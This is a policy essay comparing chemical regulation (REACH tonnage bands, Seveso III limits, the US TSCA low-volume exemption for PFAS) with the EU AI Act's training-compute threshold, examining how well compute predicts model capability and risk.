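Assessing only people's use of finished fluoropolymer products would miss most of the exposure. Manufacturers have used PFOA and then GenX to make fluoropolymers, and Halleux links the plants to heavy contamination of soil and groundwater. Germany's government wants separate treatment for fluoropolymers. The case for this is plausible, but it covers only finished products such as pans and cables, from which such large, stable molecules are unlikely to enter the body.

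Defenders of hazard triggers reply that exposure is often poorly known. Large-scale production of PFAS began in the 1940s, but it took until 2023 for the Forever Pollution Project, an investigation by journalists, to estimate that nearly 23,000 sites in Europe were contaminated enough to need official attention. Studies have found PFAS in every young European tested. Better monitoring could have revealed this earlier, but someone would have had to pay for it and know which of thousands of substances to look for.

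Rules based on exposure are also harder to police. An inspector can buy a jacket and have a laboratory test it for a banned substance, but has to visit a factory, perhaps repeatedly, to check that it keeps its emissions low. ECHA's risk committee wants every industrial site that continues to use PFAS to have a management plan and monitor its emissions. The socio-economic committee supported the idea but could not determine whether the burden would be proportionate.

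Specific assessments also take time, which would add to the delays campaigners already criticise. Cefic has called for a "strategic discussion" at EU level before authorities submit a proposal, and the Commission's abandoned plans included a similar mandatory step. Such a step could stop weak proposals before they took up years of work, but the European Environmental Bureau and the lawyers' group ClientEarth objected that it could also keep a known carcinogen on sale for longer.

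The case for acting on hazard is strongest for persistent substances. If assessors underestimate exposure to a PFAS, the contamination remains even after regulators tighten the rules, and every further release adds to it. With a solvent that breaks down within days, concentrations would soon fall. A 2026 study for the Commission, which Halleux cites, estimated that cleaning up PFAS in Europe would cost between €330 billion and €1.7 trillion by 2050. The industry's case for assessing each use first is much stronger for a substance that degrades quickly and stays in closed equipment.

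## Rules that combine quantity and hazard

Lawmakers have tried to cover the gaps in tonnage bands and hazard classification with rules that use quantity and hazard together. In some, a suspected hazard changes what the law requires at a given tonnage. In others, the hazard is already known, and quantity determines how soon or how strictly the law applies.

### Predicted hazards in the lowest band

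REACH Annex III determines whether an older substance at 1 to 10 tonnes a year qualifies for reduced testing. ECHA traces the annex to the European Parliament's first reading of REACH in 2005, when members wanted to avoid unnecessary tests on low-volume substances with no predicted risk. New substances do not qualify and always need the full basic data.

The criteria, reproduced in REACH Online's *Annex III*, depend on predictions and on how people use the substance. Tonnage has no further effect once the substance is in the band.

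| What models or other evidence predict | Dispersive use, such as in consumer products | Contained industrial use |
|---|---|---|
| CMR in category 1A or 1B, PBT or vPvB | Full basic data | Full basic data |
| Any other health or environmental hazard | Full basic data | Physical and chemical data only |
| No hazard | Physical and chemical data only | Physical and chemical data only |

The predictions often come from computer models that compare a substance's molecular structure with those of substances that laboratories have already tested.

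ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) gives the example of a substance in a hobby glue. The company searches public databases, checks model predictions and finds no sign of a hazard. Consumers use the glue, but consumer use alone does not trigger the full requirements, so the company only has to provide physical and chemical data such as the melting point and flammability. If a comparison with a similar substance suggested that this one irritates the skin, the company would have to provide the full basic data. In another example, models predict that a substance may be a carcinogen, but the company has data showing that it is not. The substance also has no dispersive uses and no other predicted hazards, so it qualifies for the reduced data requirements.

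Annex III improves on tonnage alone by using predictions, which cost much less than laboratory tests, and type of use, which the EPA's ExpoCast researchers found to be a better guide to exposure than volume. Its weakness is that the tests it requires may not cover the predicted hazard. If a model predicts that a 5-tonne substance harms fertility, the company must test it on skin, bacteria and water fleas, but does not have to study fertility.

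### Why so few companies used the reduction

Companies used the reduction for only 256 of the 9,520 substances in the lowest band, or 2.7%. Several things probably kept the number low.

To help companies decide whether a substance met the Annex III criteria, ECHA published an inventory of substances likely to meet them, drawing on existing classifications, experimental databases and model predictions. The inventory had 64,899 entries in May 2016, according to Environmental Protection's *ECHA Publishes Annex III Inventory* (2016). A company whose substance was listed could still argue for reduced information requirements, but had to justify this in its dossier.

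A substance's absence from the inventory was not conclusive either. The company still had to search other registrations and notifications, look for experimental results, consult models and document its reasoning. ECHA acknowledged that this takes considerable resources and expertise in interpreting model predictions. A small firm might therefore have to hire a toxicologist to show that it was exempt from toxicological tests.

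Many companies also had little to gain from a reduced registration. The European Commission found that 3,520 of the substances with full basic data were also registered above 10 tonnes, so most of the necessary studies should already have existed and companies could share them. But this explains only part of the low uptake, because the share rises to just 4% even if we exclude those substances and assume that all 256 reduced registrations were for substances registered only in the lowest band.

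Article 74 of REACH also encourages companies to submit the full basic data, by waiving the registration fee in the lowest band if the dossier contains them. Each of the eight importers of nine tonnes would save €1,558 by submitting those data. ECHA's decision scheme includes the question of whether a company wants to save the fee. New tests usually cost much more than the fee, so the waiver probably matters most to companies that already have the data or can share the cost among many registrants.

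Annex III spared companies less testing than Parliament had hoped, partly because the full requirements applied unless a company did the work to claim the reduction. This was arguably good for public health, since nearly every registered substance now has at least the basic data.

### Earlier deadlines for hazardous substances

When REACH took effect, companies could not test and register tens of thousands of existing substances at once. Article 23 spread the work over three deadlines, mostly by tonnage, but it put two hazardous groups under the first deadline.

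| Deadline | Most substances | CMR, category 1A or 1B | Very toxic to aquatic life, with long-term effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | 1 tonne or more | 100 tonnes or more |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more | Already due | Already due |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 tonne or more | Already due | 1 tonne or more |

A company making 5 tonnes a year of a known carcinogen had to register it by November 2010, while a company making the same amount of an unclassified substance had until May 2018. The earlier deadline gave authorities information on the most worrying substances first, and it cost the company relatively little because it did not increase the number of tests the carcinogen needed.

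The rule could bring forward the registration deadline only for substances already known to be hazardous. An unrecognised carcinogen made at 5 tonnes a year did not have to be registered until 2018, like other substances made in that quantity.

Britain set up its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, and companies must submit their data again to the UK authorities. The original deadline was October 2023, but the government extended it after companies raised concerns about the cost, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Opinion*. The new deadlines were October 2026, 2028 and 2030, depending on tonnage and hazard. Ranger (2026), in *EU REACH regulation*, reports that in December 2025 the government confirmed plans to postpone them again, to October 2029, 2030 and 2031.

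The new timetable delays the first group by three years and the last by only one, which shrinks the gap between them from four years to two. The longest delay therefore falls on the substances that the staging was meant to prioritise. A government can easily weaken staged deadlines in this way, because it can postpone the urgent cases without changing any hazard criteria or tonnage limits.

### Volume as a way to rank known hazards

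Authorisation uses quantity after authorities have agreed that a substance is hazardous. The candidate list is much longer than the authorisation list, so ECHA has to choose which substances to recommend. Article 58(3) of REACH normally gives priority to substances with PBT or vPvB properties, wide dispersive use or high volumes.

Suppose two solvents are on the candidate list as category 1B carcinogens. Hundreds of small workshops together use 5,000 tonnes of one each year to clean metal parts, while a single factory uses 4 tonnes of the other in closed equipment. ECHA would normally recommend the first solvent for the authorisation list before the second, because many more workers could breathe it in.

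Tonnage is more useful here than in registration because the hazard is already known, and authorities can consider tonnage alongside what they know about uses. The criteria in Article 58(3) are alternatives, so a PBT substance made in small amounts can have priority because of its properties alone.

Ranking substances by volume before checking them for hazards is riskier. Brooke and Burns (2010), in *Environmental prioritisation of low production volume substances under REACH*, tested British criteria for nominating substances for authorisation. They looked at 7,829 substances that individual companies supplied at 10 to 1,000 tonnes a year. A Commission working group had already reviewed substances supplied at more than 1,000 tonnes a year for PBT properties.

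They compared the list with existing hazard classifications and with Danish, Canadian and international screening lists. They then used models to remove substances that did not seem to fit the PBT criteria, and searched for measured data and information on uses. This left 184 substances, about 2% of the original list. Of these, 103 were high priority because they appeared to meet the screening criteria and to have widespread dispersive uses. Another 66 were medium priority and 15 were low, mainly because nobody seemed to use them.

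None of the 184 was a confirmed PBT or vPvB substance. The list dated from the early 1990s, and Brooke and Burns did not ask companies for data and left out inorganic and complex substances. Still, a desk study had reduced nearly 8,000 substances to a number that authorities could examine individually. The tonnage of the 103 high-priority substances had been too low for the earlier review of high-volume substances, even though the available evidence already gave reason for concern.

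### Limits that depend on the hazard

The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012, which aims to prevent major industrial accidents, sets a different quantity limit for each kind of danger. It is named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. REACH counts tonnes per year, but Seveso III counts the largest amount of a substance that is or may be on a site at any one time, because the size of a fire or toxic cloud depends on how much is there when the accident happens.

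Each hazard category has a lower and an upper limit, and some substances have limits of their own.

| Category or substance | Lower limit (tonnes) | Upper limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acutely toxic, category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Acutely toxic, category 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Hazardous to aquatic life, category 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |

At the lower limit, the operator must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At the upper limit, it must also write a safety report and an emergency plan.

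A site often holds several dangerous substances, each below its own limit. The operator therefore divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its limit, Q, and adds the results. The directive applies if

Σ qᵢ/Qᵢ ≥ 1

Suppose a site holds 3 tonnes of a category 1 toxic substance, whose lower limit is 5 tonnes, and 25 tonnes of a category 2 toxic substance, whose lower limit is 50 tonnes. The sum is 3/5 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site is covered even though neither substance reaches its limit. With the upper limits of 20 and 200 tonnes, the sum is 3/20 + 25/200 = 0.275, so the stricter duties do not apply.

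The operator calculates separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, so a toxic substance and a flammable one count toward the same sum only if one of them has both properties. The operator can ignore a substance if it amounts to no more than 2% of its limit and is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

Seveso III combines quantity and hazard more completely than the other rules. A tonne of a category 1 toxic substance counts ten times as much towards the lower limit as a tonne in category 2, whereas both would fall into the same REACH tonnage band. The directive also adds up the fractions of each substance's limit that an operator holds, so an operator cannot avoid it by holding moderate amounts of many substances. The mixture factor for REACH would apply similar reasoning to people's combined exposure.

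The sum only works if somebody has classified the substances correctly, since an unclassified substance adds nothing to it. This is less of a problem for Seveso III, which deals mainly with fires, explosions and acute poisoning, because REACH requires companies to test for these dangers from 1 tonne a year. A similar sum for carcinogens would have to rely on studies that most substances never undergo.

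### PFAS and the US low-volume exemption

In the United States, a known or suspected hazard can cancel an exemption based on volume. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must normally notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. Since 2016, production cannot start until the EPA has reviewed the notice and decided how likely the chemical is to pose an unreasonable risk. A company planning to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which has a 30-day review.

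The EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) made all PFAS ineligible for this exemption from 17 January 2025, along with a related exemption for chemicals with low releases and exposure. The EPA had already adopted the exclusion as a policy in 2021, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

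For example, a company that wants to make 800 kilograms a year of a new coating ingredient can apply for the exemption unless the ingredient is a PFAS. A PFAS must go through the full review even if nobody has tested that particular chemical and found it harmful. This makes it harder to replace a restricted PFAS with a less-studied relative. The EPA also argues that the longer review lets it judge a PFAS's hazards more accurately.

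The same rule excludes certain PBT chemicals, partly on the basis of exposure. The EPA was concerned about those likely to escape into the environment and reach people or wildlife at potentially unreasonable levels. For all other chemicals, companies using either exemption must now wait for the EPA's approval before starting production. The EPA expected the full set of changes to cost industry about $203,000 a year and to save the agency about $1.1 million.

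REACH has no similar exception to its one-tonne limit. A company that makes 800 kilograms of a new PFAS in the EU does not have to register it, although the proposed restriction on the whole group would cover such small amounts.

The US exclusion was still in force in June 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA was exceeding both the 90-day limit for full reviews and the 30-day limit for exemptions, with 571 submissions waiting on 1 June. Sending more chemicals to full review improves safety only if the agency has enough staff to examine them properly.

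Congress may also change the exemptions. House and Senate committees released draft bills in January and February 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*. The Senate draft would write modified versions of both exemptions into the statute (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The exclusion of PFAS is now set by regulation, and a future administration could try to reverse it through a new rule.

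### The REACH revision that the Commission dropped

In October 2020 the European Commission announced a revision of REACH that would have changed how the law combines tonnage and hazard. According to AgencyIQ's *REACH revision status report* (2023), officials were considering in March 2023 whether to require companies in the lowest tonnage band to provide cell tests for general toxicity and hormonal effects, and data on how the body absorbs and breaks down a substance.

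Officials also considered requiring a study of repeated exposure and reproduction at low tonnage. To limit testing, they discussed triggers based on how long a substance is likely to stay in the body. One trigger would have used a model's prediction for substances that dissolve at least a thousand times more readily in a fatty solvent than in water. This approach resembles Annex III, except that the tests would have covered some of the serious hazards that the basic data miss.

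To offset the cost, the Commission proposed dropping some existing animal tests, including the single-dose poisoning study in the lowest band and the 12-month study and second prenatal study in the highest. It was also considering dropping the cancer study. The plan would therefore have narrowed the difference between the bands by requiring more information at low tonnage and fewer animal studies at high tonnage.

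The revision also covered more than the tonnage bands. Kostić and Koekkoek (2025), who followed the negotiations for the Dutch parliament, list other possible changes in *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship*, including registration of polymers, a mixture factor, and a shorter procedure for restricting harmful substances in consumer products. They found that the industry association Cefic had been willing to make concessions on polymers, low tonnages and combined effects a few years earlier, but was much less willing by 2025. The Commission's priorities had also shifted towards simplification and competitiveness.

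The proposal was due by the end of 2023 but was postponed several times. On 26 September 2025 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on it. IFRA's *REACH revision* (2025) repeats accounts that the board thought the Commission had not justified the proposal well enough or properly assessed its effects on the industry's competitiveness. A month later Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told ministers there was no timeline, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

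On 27 April 2026 Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision of REACH. She argued that reopening it would be unhelpful when companies needed certainty and predictability. Ranger reports that the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision.

The Commission still plans to simplify REACH and strengthen enforcement, with better border controls and more market checks, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026). Ministers approved the package to simplify chemical labelling and related rules on 19 November 2026. The package also postpones the application of revised CLP rules from January 2028 to January 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

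Some changes for low-tonnage substances could still happen. The Commission can amend REACH's annexes through committees of national officials, with a much smaller role for Parliament than in a full revision. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), this route could add data requirements at low tonnage, but not the registration of polymers. The article points out that CLP's new hazard classes also came from amendments to annexes, so such changes can have large effects.

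The tests for each band are in the annexes, but the rule that a chemical safety report is needed only from 10 tonnes is in Article 14. The Commission could therefore amend the annexes to require tests that reveal more hazards in the lowest band, but it would need new legislation to make companies assess the resulting risks. Its own 2020 recommendation on known CMR substances would also need new legislation. In September, Lorusso wrote in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) that it was not yet clear which of the planned changes the Commission would pursue.

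## Whether training compute plays the role of tonnage

Tonnage and training compute are both available before anyone has tested the product. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure, but regulators use compute to predict what a model can do, which is closer to hazard.

### Estimating compute from size and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute, C, is therefore roughly

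C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

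The formula is simple but works well. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), compared it with a more detailed calculation for the Meta model. The detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's rated speed and the share of that speed it achieves. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of their rated speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

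The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Chemical companies can measure their tonnage more precisely, but the error matters less for AI because leading models use at least ten times as much compute as ordinary ones.

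Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to whether it exceeds a compute threshold.

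### What a developer has to count

REACH lets a company subtract exempt tonnes, such as those used in product development. The European Commission's guidelines on AI need similar rules, because developers use compute for many things besides the final training run.

| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Research experiments that only teach the staff something |
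| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger "parent" model that the new one learns from |
| | Testing the model |

The rule on parent models excludes much of the compute behind a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses its 405-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the new model's total. If the new model has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, its total is about 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold. That total excludes the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model,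 which made it able to write useful text. If the company published the text, it would not have to count the 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP either.

The exclusion has practical reasons. A developer may not know how much compute went into somebody else's model, and Erben and colleagues found no reliable way to work out how much of a parent model's training ends up as ability in the new model. But with the exclusion, two models with the same counted compute may have benefited from very different amounts of computation.

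The compute used for experiments is another large omission. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this for developers including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Leaving experiments out is reasonable, since their results can benefit many later models, but a compute threshold then reflects only a small part of what a company has invested in a model's abilities.

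Experts have also changed their minds about post-training, which includes fine-tuning and any other training after the main run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. A year later Heim co-wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, which recommended counting everything that directly updates the model's parameters. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Heim and his co-authors acknowledged that they would not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

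### Staying below a compute threshold

A chemical company can avoid the duties that start at 10 tonnes by holding its sales at 9.9 tonnes, but this doesn't make its substance any less toxic. An AI developer that cuts training compute to stay below a threshold, however, normally ends up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler see this as a major advantage of compute thresholds, because avoiding the rule also reduces the danger it is meant to address.

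The advantage shrinks if the developer can make up for the lost compute in ways that do not count, such as distillation from a parent model. Thresholds may also push research towards the methods that the counting rules treat most leniently. An early worry was that a developer could get around the limit by merging several models that were each below it. Erben and colleagues found no evidence that this was becoming common, and the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train all the merged models.

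A developer could also under-report its compute or fail to declare a training run. Regulators can compare the estimate based on parameters with the one based on hardware, ask cloud companies for usage records, protect whistleblowers, and investigate models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Cloud records would be the strongest check, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer can spread its work over several providers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, argues that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to a government about it. That is plausible for the largest companies, but less so for a company just above the line, since 10²⁵ FLOP cost only about $7 million by one estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.

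### Closer to hazard than to exposure

Tonnage changes with demand, but training compute is fixed when training ends. If customers buy twice as much of a solvent, its tonnage doubles and more of it probably reaches people. A model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP keeps that figure whether ten people use it or a billion do, and anyone who has the finished parameters can copy them at almost no cost.

The closest match to tonnage is therefore how much people use a model, which a regulator could measure in users, queries or the compute used to run it. This comparison is an inference, since neither Heim and Koessler nor Erben and colleagues discuss tonnage.

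If customers of the 70-billion-parameter model generate a trillion tokens a day, running it takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations a day. After 45 days, the company has used as much compute to run the model as to train it. If customers generate only a billion tokens a day, reaching that point takes about 123 years. Training compute is the same in both cases, although exposure differs by a factor of a thousand.

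Heim and Koessler, however, expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so the failure of such a model would cause more harm. Compute would then indicate exposure indirectly, through capability.

This is probably true of a leading model and a very weak one, but less reliable among good models, because large models are expensive to run. A company that expects many users has reason to train a smaller model on more data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in models that anyone can download. Many of the most widely used models may therefore be relatively small.

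Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. But user numbers are hard to know before release, and may never be known for a downloadable model. A regulator can ask a chemical importer for last year's tonnage, but a developer that has published its model's parameters cannot count the people running copies on their own computers.

Compute resembles tonnage as a sign of who can afford to comply. Large sales help pay for toxicity tests, and a company that can pay for a large training run can usually pay for dangerous-capability tests. A given amount of compute becomes a less reliable sign over time, because its price falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year.

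### From compute to general capability

Using compute to predict danger relies on three relationships, each supported by weaker evidence than the one before. More compute should make a model better at predicting text, better prediction should improve its general ability, and greater general ability should increase its dangerous abilities.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, a pattern called a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. This relationship is the best-supported step in the chain from compute to harm, but predicting the next token accurately does not in itself harm anyone.

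Training compute helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks but is an unreliable guide to its performance on any one task. Over the past decade, the compute used to train leading models grew by about eight orders of magnitude, and their abilities also grew enormously. This is strong evidence of a broad connection between compute and ability, but it does not show that a model trained with twice the compute of its rival will be better.

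A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

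Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by a company that develops language models, gives further examples, such as Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforming Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Such comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they concern parameter counts rather than compute. A small model can take more compute to train than a large one if it is trained on enough data. The Commission's guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and one with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10²².

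### From general to dangerous capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on AI safety benchmarks follow general ability. The researchers combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results closely tracked both the capability score and training compute. More capable models tended to do better on one of the safety benchmarks, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. This supports using compute as a warning sign, although answering exam questions is much easier than helping someone carry out an attack.

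Evidence from 2026 on hacking roughly supports the same conclusion. Researchers have measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. If hacking ability followed general ability, open-weight models should lag by about the same amount in both.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
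| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general figure comes from Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The figure from Britain's AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It is lower than the lag of 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. The October figure is for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai. The lags are similar enough to suggest that hacking ability broadly follows general ability, but the open models may be somewhat further behind in hacking. The measurements cover different models and dates, so a difference of two or three months between the lags could have other causes.

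Individual tests give less consistent results. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored below both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Rankings can also change between fields. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 in overall capability by 166 points to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. A regulator who relied on the overall scores would have misjudged which model was better at software engineering.

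Biology is the clearest exception to the rule that danger comes with general ability. Specialised models trained on DNA or proteins lack general skills such as essay writing, but they may be able to design biological molecules that a much larger chatbot cannot. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 (2025) has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula, its training compute was roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the AI Act's threshold. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) describes the use of Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and reports that 16 of the designs produced working viruses.

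These viruses do not infect people, and the work needed skilled biologists and a laboratory. Still, the result shows that a model can have a specialised and potentially dangerous ability at a compute level where a general model would attract little attention. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, addressed this with a limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general limit. The Seveso III directive on industrial accidents similarly sets a lower limit for phosgene than for chlorine. Lawmakers can set such limits only for dangers they already know about.

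### Getting more from the same compute

Several developments have made a given amount of compute a less reliable sign of ability. The oldest is better algorithms. Research from 2024, summarised by MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates and finds close agreement, at around three to four times a year.

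Recent progress may be much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. It finds that the compute needed, including the effect of post-training improvements, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Suppose a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train has a dangerous ability. A year later, another developer could match it with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the threefold rate, 6 × 10²³ at the 16-fold rate and 1.7 × 10²³ at the 60-fold rate. The higher estimates probably include some gains from learning from stronger models, so they may overstate how much algorithms alone have improved.

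Other research suggests that small developers gain less from better algorithms than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. A summary by their group, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the rest to methods that help more as compute increases. If so, a company with little compute cannot get the full benefit of these methods, and compute remains a better filter than the headline figures suggest.

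Changes in post-training have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance more abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for the main training run as for post-training. In late 2024 they learned to train models to reason step by step before answering, which gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main run. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. The saving is a rough estimate and varies between tasks.

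Reasoning training had a large effect on ability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs once the easy gains from post-training ran out, so the weakening of the link between training compute and ability may be partly temporary.

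GLM-5.3 shows what can happen in the meantime. According to SemiAnalysis, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. Z.ai also advertised the model's "emergent cyber capabilities". A regulator who counted only the main training run would have measured the same compute for both models. The Commission's broader definition would include the post-training compute, but that may not be enough to move the model across a threshold.

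Reasoning also uses compute after training, each time somebody asks a question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the harder tasks models become able to solve often take many steps, which makes them expensive to run. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Someone who spent much less might not have got a working attack from the same model.

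A model can become more capable if a user lets it work for longer. This has no close parallel in chemistry, where a solvent's toxicity does not depend on how much a customer spends on it. The compute used to run a model therefore partly indicates exposure and partly affects hazard, and the training total reflects neither.

### The sceptics and their critics

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds, and the company's policy paper is based on her 2024 essay. Hooker and Cohere argue that data quality and better methods can matter more than compute, and that a fixed limit will quickly become outdated. They also argue that capability differs from risk, which depends on safeguards and on how people use a model. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those in medicine and aviation, such as low birth weight, where the measured quantity is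 clearly connected to harm.

Later evidence supports much of this. GPT-5 and GLM-5.3 improved on earlier models without a larger main training run. Capability also differs from risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. A closed model with the same abilities and strong safeguards would pose less risk.

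One of Cohere's objections in July 2024 was that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so regulators would miss present dangers. That objection was soon outdated, because Meta released a 405-billion-parameter model that same month, trained with nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues later worried that too many models would exceed the threshold. Their forecasts of how many would do so between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, and at the upper end no regulator could examine them all closely.

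Defenders accept that compute is a crude measure but say critics expect too much of it. Like Heim and Koessler, Transformer argues that compute should determine which models developers must test, not which restrictions apply. Without a first filter, every start-up would have to pay for dangerous-capability tests, nearly all of which would find nothing. User numbers and evidence of actual harm become available only after release, when it may be too late. The Commission similarly calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

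Experience with chemicals supports the defenders of compute thresholds. Tonnage is also a poor guide to people's exposure, yet the EU has used it to set priorities for decades. A first filter can be less precise than a medical threshold, but it needs some way of catching what it misses, and REACH has often lacked one at low tonnages.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what the filter is for. If regulators want to see new dangers when they first appear, they can watch the few models trained with the most compute and raise the threshold as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues prefer this approach and suggest targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If regulators want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, they have to lower the threshold as methods improve, and it soon also catches hundreds of harmless models. Tonnage bands do not have this problem, because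 ten tonnes of a solvent is the same amount in any year.

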